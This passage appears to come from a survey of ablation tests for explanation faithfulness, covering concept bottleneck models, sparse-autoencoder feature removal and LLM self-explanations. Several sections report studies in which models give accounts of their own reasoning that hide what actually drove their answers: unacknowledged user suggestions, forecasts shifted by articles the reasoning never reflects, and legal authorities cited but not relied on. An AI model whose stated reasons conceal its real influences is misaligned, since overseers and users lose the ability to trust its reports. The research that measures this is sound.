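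Keeping only the two favourable hypotheses raises the gap to 3.2, which would make the sufficiency score negative. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that a subset of learned image concepts can give a higher class score than the full set.

### What breaks the simple case

Because the probability is a nonlinear function of the gap, the terms add up in the gap but not in the probability, as with redundant words. The probability of "positive" starts at 0.917. Zeroing "cast" lowers it by 0.271 and zeroing "story" lowers it by 0.148, but zeroing both lowers it by 0.562, more than the two drops combined. If the model passes the scores through further hidden layers, a hypothesis may have no fixed term, because its effect depends on the other scores.

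With a bias of 4 instead of 0.2, the probability starts at 0.998, and zeroing "cast" lowers it by only 0.010. The drop is small even though the term is still 1.8, because the bias alone is enough for the model to predict "positive". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) therefore left the bias out of a classifier they used to measure how much concept scores reveal about a bird's species.

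Many small terms can hide the reasons for a prediction in a similar way. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) shows an explanation of how a model with no limit on the number of concepts classified a dog photograph. The class score was 25.29 and the bias was only −0.05. The ten concepts with the largest contributions explained almost none of the score, and most of it came from the "sum of 4512 other features".

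Shi and colleagues divide the concept scores by the length of the whole score vector, so zeroing one score shortens the vector and enlarges the other terms. If the film-review classifier did this, the "cast" term would be 1.38. Zeroing it would enlarge the other two terms by 38%, so the gap would fall by only 1.26. If the model is also limited to five concepts, a sixth can move up when the tester zeroes one of the five.

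Shi and colleagues tested their model on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where its accuracy was 81.7%. They kept or removed the concepts that contributed most and compared them with randomly chosen ones:

| Number of concepts | Accuracy keeping only the top ones | Keeping only random ones | Removing the top ones | Removing random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
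| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The random concepts came from the roughly ten that supported each prediction, so they often overlapped with the top ones, which makes the comparison demanding. The results for keeping one and three concepts are better evidence that the ranking is faithful than the result for keeping five, because the model uses only five per class anyway.

### A path around the hypothesis

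Zeroing a selected item may have no effect because the model can reach its answer another way. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020) tested this with multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One network reads the question and produces a few words as a hypothesis. A second reads the question, the hypothesis and the possible answers.

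The second network could ignore the hypothesis, so they also trained a simple classifier that never sees the question. It compares the words of the hypothesis with the words of each answer, which forces the first network to produce useful words. At test time, they zeroed the hypothesis in the input of the second network:

| How the hypothesis was trained | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with it zeroed |
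|---|---|---|
| Without the simple classifier | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| With it, three words | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| With it, five words | 70.9% | 60.7% |
| To state the answer, up to 30 words | 66.7% | 48.4% |

Without the simple classifier, the hypotheses were meaningless and the second network didn't depend on them. When the classifier was included, the three-word hypotheses affected some of the answers. For a question about what the sun is ultimately responsible for, the model produced the hypothesis "life world existence" and correctly chose "life on earth", but it chose "heat" when the hypothesis was zeroed. For a question about what eating lunch can cause, the hypothesis "headache headaches pain" led to the wrong answer, and zeroing it produced the correct answer, "heartburn".

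The 30-word hypotheses produced the largest fall, but human raters found them less reasonable than the five-word ones. The second network had always received a hypothesis in training, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar zeros, especially when there are many of them. Replacing the hypothesis with one from another question would help separate the effect of the zeros from the effect of losing the original hypothesis.

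The simple classifier has no path around the hypothesis. On its own, it reached 58.0% accuracy with three words, so removing that path lowered accuracy by 12 points.

Some concept bottleneck models have such a path by design. Concept embedding models, for example, give the output layer both the score that users see for each concept and an internal vector for that concept. Saralajew and colleagues found that one of these models identified 67.5% of birds correctly, but a simple classifier using only the visible scores identified 52.2%. A classifier using the internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores.

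### Zero can mean "false"

For a yes/no hypothesis, a score of zero usually means "no". Setting the score for "the review praises the cast" to zero therefore marks the review as *not* praising the cast, instead of withholding that information from the classifier.

A tester can come closer to "unknown" by replacing the score with its average over many inputs, $\bar{s}_j$. In the additive model, the two operations lower the gap by different amounts:

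$$\text{zeroing: } w_j s_j \qquad\qquad \text{averaging: } w_j(s_j - \bar{s}_j)$$

If the average score for praising the cast is 0.6, replacing the review's score with the average lowers the gap by 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6, compared with 1.8 for zeroing it. The choice matters even more for a review that doesn't mention the cast and scores 0, because zeroing changes nothing while using the average raises the gap by 1.2. That increase shows that the lack of praise had counted against the film.

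The effect of zeroing a score also depends on its scale. Suppose a developer rewrites the "cast" score to run from −1 to 1, halves its weight to 1.0 and adds 1.0 to the bias. Every prediction stays the same, and the review's score becomes 0.8. But zeroing it now lowers the gap by 0.8 instead of 1.8, because zero is now the middle of the scale. Replacing the score with its average still lowers the gap by 0.6, but the average may be a value that no real input has, or one that doesn't fit the other scores.

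Training can introduce the same confusion. Shi and colleagues labelled training images with an object detector, but used it to check only for concepts associated with each image's class. For their main model, they counted every other concept as absent. People checked a sample of those other concepts that had high scores and found 72.9% of them in the images. Shi and colleagues recommend treating unchecked concepts as "unknown rather than negative".

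They also set the score of every concept that the detector had not confirmed to zero, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 50.7%. The change corrected 27% of the original errors but made 44% of the originally correct predictions wrong. The detector misses many visible concepts, so the test removed scores for concepts that were in the image as well as false scores.

### When a score contains more than its name

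*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept's score carries information about the label that the concept itself does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this as

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_j$ is the model's score, $C_j$ is the concept's true value and $Y$ is the label. For example, a model may have learned to raise its "curved beak" score whenever it recognises a species that has a curved beak, even if the beak is hidden. Zeroing the score could change the prediction and so prove that the score matters, but the shape of the beak may have played no part.

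Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage in a standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs. Classifiers that received the concepts people had marked in each picture reached at most 37.5% accuracy on the 200 species. Classification from the concept scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model, trained on the same labels, reached 57.2%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because only one person labelled each picture and a graded score can express more than a yes or no.

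Most researchers train on labels that are identical for every picture of a species, which encourages a model to recognise the species first. With those labels, predictions based on one model's scores were 72% accurate. Accuracy fell to 43% when Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which means that much of the information had come from elsewhere in the picture.

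They then blurred the body part that each concept names. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than after blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the tests. In the model restricted to small patches, scores fell much further for concepts about the head than for those about other parts. That model often used the head as a clue to the wings or tail.

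Blurring the beak tests whether the concept's score depends on that part of the picture, and setting the score to zero tests whether the prediction depends on the score. Both tests are needed to support the claim that the model classified the bird by its curved beak.

Other tests for leakage compare the information in the scores with the information they should contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the model's scores and another on the true concept labels, and measures how much better the first one does. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models with the concept labels shuffled between images, so that the labels contain no information about the class. It found strong leakage in a popular model whose output layer gets class information from continuous scores.

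However, a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 for leakage because it predicted the label from the image and didn't use its concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523.

### Zeroing features shared by an answer and its reasoning

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues zeroed concepts inside language models without a built-in bottleneck. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

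They ran each model twice on a question, once answering directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and kept the cases where both answers agreed. They recorded the features active at the point of answering in each run. For the set $S$ of features active in both, they subtracted the features' contribution from the direct run's internal state $r$ and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

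$$r' = r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i, \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature adds to the internal state. The subtraction removes exact terms, as in the film-review example, but the later layers are nonlinear.

The study covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. These are some of the average falls across layers, with three of the comparisons. ARC-Easy contains science questions, LogiQA logic questions and GSM8K school maths problems:

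| Model and questions | Shared features | Random features active only in the direct run | Random features of equal total size | The largest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.924 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.066 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.036 |

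The random results range from 0.01 to 0.20, although Wang and colleagues describe them as close to zero. On ARC-Easy, the shared features clearly matter more than random ones for Qwen3 8B, but for Llama 3.1, random features produced over half the effect of the shared ones.

The random control was also weaker than intended. It should have removed as many features as the shared set contains, but there were usually too few available. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 had on average 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 that were active in the direct run alone. As another check, the researchers zeroed features that were active only in the reasoning run. These features contribute nothing to the direct run, so zeroing them should have changed nothing, but the average falls were between 0.008 and 0.096. Some of the other effects may therefore come from the procedure itself.

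The largest features did about as well as the shared ones. The shared features could therefore matter because they tend to be large, rather than because the written reasoning also activates them.

Wang and colleagues next zeroed additional features along with the shared ones, to see whether they had missed anything important. They report changes of −0.006 to −0.12 but don't explain the minus sign. Zeroing the shared features alone produced about 91% of the fall caused by zeroing every active feature, so zeroing the additional ones probably increased the fall slightly.

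They also tried the opposite test, replacing the internal state with the shared features' contribution alone. On the three sets of multiple-choice questions, this restored an average of 105% of the probability lost when the whole state was set to zero, compared with 45% for the same number of random features. But for Llama 3.1, random features restored 92% to 94%. The autoencoder adds the same constant whichever features the tester keeps, and a strong constant could account for some of this.

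Removing the features that coded for the answer letters hardly changed the effect, so the shared features were not simply codes for those letters. Removing features that appeared in more than 90% of the questions reduced the effect more. On average, 87% of it remained, but only 30% remained for Llama 3.1 on LogiQA, where much of the effect may reflect the question format.

The amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted how much that overlap mattered. A question with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average fall, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some features with large effects also matched nothing in the written reasoning. Because the researchers changed internal features and not the reasoning text, a large fall shows that the answer depended on features active in both runs, but not that it depended on the reasoning the model wrote.

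## Do large language models rely on the evidence they name?

A language model can write its own rationale. If a user asks which words made it call the film review positive, it may answer "moving" and "superb". Researchers call this a *self-explanation*. Attention and gradient scores come from the network's calculations on the review, but a self-explanation is more generated text, which can sound reasonable whether or not the words it names affected the classification. But it is easy to test by ablation, because it names the words to remove.

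### Redacting the words a model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, developed an early version of this test for chat models. For a film review, it has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or "unknown".
2. Ask it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
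3. Replace those words with a marker that reads "REDACTED".
4. Show the model the redacted review in a new chat and ask the first question again.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review. The new chat prevents the earlier requests from influencing the second answer. The test needs only the model's written answers, so it also works when users can't see the probabilities. But like other tests that count changed answers, it is coarser than comprehensiveness.

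Madsen and colleagues also asked models to write the redacted text themselves, or to edit the text so that its label would change. They tested five models on four tasks, using only cases the model had classified correctly. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redacted texts for Falcon 40B. Faithfulness also depended on the task, and the largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on two of the other tasks.

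Madsen and colleagues consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. A passed check also has limits, because a model could pass by redacting the whole review, although they did not see this happen.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) repeated the test with one-word explanations. On short texts labelled by sentiment, redacting the word that the model named changed the prediction in 12% of cases for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one. Often no single word can change a prediction, and redacting the word with the largest measured effect did so in only 34% and 30% of cases. The words that the models named therefore changed the prediction between a third and a half as often as was roughly possible.

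Training the smaller model to name these influential words raised its rate on the same task from 12% to 30%. The training directly targeted what the test measures, but the models' classification performance did not change significantly, so the gain probably came from better explanations. Training on one type of explanation also improved other types.

Better-looking explanations are not always more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were better at writing edits that changed their own decisions. Guiding the models with a rationale in the prompt produced smaller edits that agreed better with human rationales but changed the decisions less often.

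### Naming documents, suggestions and laws

Many systems retrieve documents for a model to read before it answers. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of documents for each of 200 controversial yes-or-no questions. The model had to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn to check the model's choice, which was right for 26% of the questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The test may be harsh where several documents make the same point.

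In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also checked for influences that models fail to name. They asked 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with an answer tentatively suggested by the user. The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion.

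They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model had rejected it, or gave the same answer at least three times anyway. They left out cases in between. These are the results for six of the eleven leading models they tested:

| Model | Named an influential suggestion | Named a suggestion that was not influential | Balanced accuracy |
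|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones, so guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 had the best score of the eleven models. Most models rarely attributed a changed answer to the suggestion that had changed it, while GPT-5 mini attributed its answers to suggestions almost regardless of their effect. The suggestions rarely changed an answer, so each model's first percentage comes from only 126 to 396 cases.

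Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the line that matched its own test results, and its balanced accuracy on these questions rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Training it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning did not improve the line in this way. After that training, the reasoning reached 0.74 on a smaller set of questions, but the final line stayed at 0.50, so a user who read only the answer would have learned nothing from the improved reasoning.

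In law, the named evidence may be a statute or an earlier case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the legal authority that a model had to apply. Seven models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. On human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the replacement changed their verdicts in 30% to 77% of cases. Some of those changes could be reactions to the new wording. In one comparison between two human rights articles, with 30 cases per model, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, while replacing the article changed 31% to 59%.

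An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the authority, because the same facts can violate two articles or neither. In a task about earlier cases, the researchers replaced only the case's name, and at most 22% of answers changed. A model could still use what the surrounding text revealed about the case. These results show that a correct citation is weak evidence that a model relied on the authority it cited, but they don't show how often models cite a law they did not use.

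### Removing news articles from a forecast

Removing a piece of evidence can also affect a model's answer and its written reasoning differently. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that reads news articles, writes out its reasoning and then gives a forecast with a probability. The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, making 1,303 removals.

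The model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same, so they ran each prompt three times and compared average probabilities. To measure changes in the reasoning, they scored how similar two texts were in their words and sequences of characters. They then calculated

$$\text{change in reasoning} = \text{similarity}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \text{similarity}(\text{original}, \text{altered})$$

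where the first term compares the original runs with one another, and the second compares them with the runs that lacked the article. Suppose the original runs have an average similarity of 0.50, and their similarity to the altered runs is 0.42. The change is then 0.08, so the reasoning changed more than it does between identical runs. If the second similarity is also 0.50, the removal had no measurable effect on the reasoning.

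The change in the forecast was only weakly related to the change in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would mean that larger changes in one always came with larger changes in the other). In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation.

The 23% is a rough estimate. It could be too high because the correction for chance applies only to the reasoning. The change in the forecast is the difference between two averages of three runs, so some of the 460 shifts could be accidental, and we wouldn't expect the reasoning to reflect those. The similarity score also measures wording, so it could miss one important new sentence in a long text. The 23% could also be too low, because the remaining 77% includes every case where the wording changed more than expected by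 chance, even if the reasoning never mentioned the article.

The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its forecast will be correct. In 78.5% of the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. This suggests that the shifts were more than slips in writing the final number. But because the probe's estimates came from the same runs as the forecasts, random differences between the runs could have caused both changes.

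When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article instead of removing a real one, the model disclosed the article's influence much more often. It adopted the false evidence and mentioned the article in 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in 2.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 23%, because they are based on mentions of the article, while the 23% is based on changes in wording.

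One reason for the weak link between forecasts and reasoning may be that the answer is largely determined before the reasoning begins. In a larger version of the forecaster, the answer given without any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the main test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Could the model have answered from memory?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unreliable for language models. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. It may also react to the redaction itself, for example by refusing to answer. Its answers can also vary between identical runs or change after a trivial edit, such as removing a comma.

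Answering from memory can explain why an answer stays the same after a removal but not why it changes, so it can't explain the 107 forecasts that changed while the reasoning stayed the same. The forecasting model also seems to have depended heavily on its articles. It was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on 26% to 33% when they didn't, although the first group of questions may also have been easier.

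The objection is stronger when removing the document doesn't change the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a model that recalls an answer from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but the model didn't use the document. Another model might read the answer in the document and rely on memory only when the document is missing. Both models would give the same answer without the document, so the test can't show which one used it.

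Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. It is good evidence that the answer did not depend on the document, but weaker evidence that the model did not use it. Zhou and colleagues test only for dependence. In their study, a suggestion counts as not influential if it matches the answer the model would have given anyway.

Testers can also check beforehand whether the model can answer from memory by asking it the question without any documents, much as they would run a classifier on an empty input.

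A model's reaction to the redaction itself is mainly a problem for tests that leave a visible marker. Madsen and colleagues got similar results from word lists and from texts the model redacted, and concluded that the marker caused no problems. But both tests use the marker, so it could have affected both in the same way. Zhou and colleagues and Sarfati and colleagues removed the item, leaving a normal prompt with less information. They also ran their prompts several times, which reduces the problem of varying answers. The objection is therefore much more serious for a single run with redacted words than for repeated runs with a whole document removed.

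### Which steps of the reasoning matter?

Written reasoning is itself a kind of rationale, and testers can ablate its steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off all the steps after it. They then measured the gap $g$ between the model's scores for the right answer and the best wrong one:

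$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupt}}}{|g_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A loss of 100 means that the model no longer favours the right answer. The researchers looked for the step with the largest average loss, excluding the first, and treated later steps as contributing little. They place this point at 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. Their detailed results are less uniform:

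| Task | Total steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Chains of logic | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70% and 85%. For two models, the last step of the logic task mattered most, so the reasoning did not become unimportant toward the end. The method also can't isolate a step because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a small loss could mean either that the model hardly relied on the corrupted step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

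Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, but its average loss was −52.5, meaning that it favoured the right answer more after the reasoning was corrupted. It could evidently answer without the full reasoning. Shortening the text may have helped, so the result doesn't show that the wrong step itself improved the answer.

Another approach is to block the answer's access to all of the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does this with an attention mask and calculates a necessity score:

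$$D_{KL}\left(p(A \mid P, C)\ \Vert\ p(A \mid P)\right)$$

This measures how much the probabilities of the answer $A$ change when the model can use the prompt $P$ but not the reasoning $C$. A larger change should mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning.

To check the score, the researchers compared two models on questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen should therefore have had the higher necessity score, but its score was lower. Gradient-based scores put the two models in the expected order.

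This may be because the hint remains in the prompt when the mask blocks the reasoning, so a model that openly follows the hint can still find its answer there. The check also covers only two models, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures faithfulness by whether a model acknowledges the hint. A model can do so without needing its written reasoning to reach the answer.

### Predicting what the model will do next

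The evidence for self-explanations looks better when the test is whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. An observer sees the model's answer to the first case and predicts its answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the observer's accuracy without and with the explanation, the score is

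$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains, averaged over five language models acting as observers, ranged from 11% to 37%.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

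Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whatever its source, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. This small difference was consistent across all five model families, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But most of the benefit didn't require special access to how the model had reached its answer.

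This helps explain how self-explanations can help predict a model's behavior and still do poorly in removal tests. Suppose a model predicts heart disease and names chest pain, age and cholesterol as its reasons. An observer could correctly infer that the model will predict a higher risk for an older patient. Yet removing the cholesterol level might not change the prediction, because the other two facts are enough to produce it. The explanation would then be informative about similar patients even though it wrongly names cholesterol as something this prediction depended on.

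The cases also differ because a model may already know the answer to a trivia question from training, but it can't recall an unfamiliar patient's age that way. The prediction scores are averages, and a gain of 37% leaves 63% of the observer's errors in place, so many individual explanations could still name the wrong evidence.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. If so, a model that is consistent under one kind of change may not be consistent under another. A doctor who wants to know how a model will handle similar patients has reason to read its explanations, but an auditor who wants to know whether one news article drove a particular forecast should remove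 that article and rerun the model several times.
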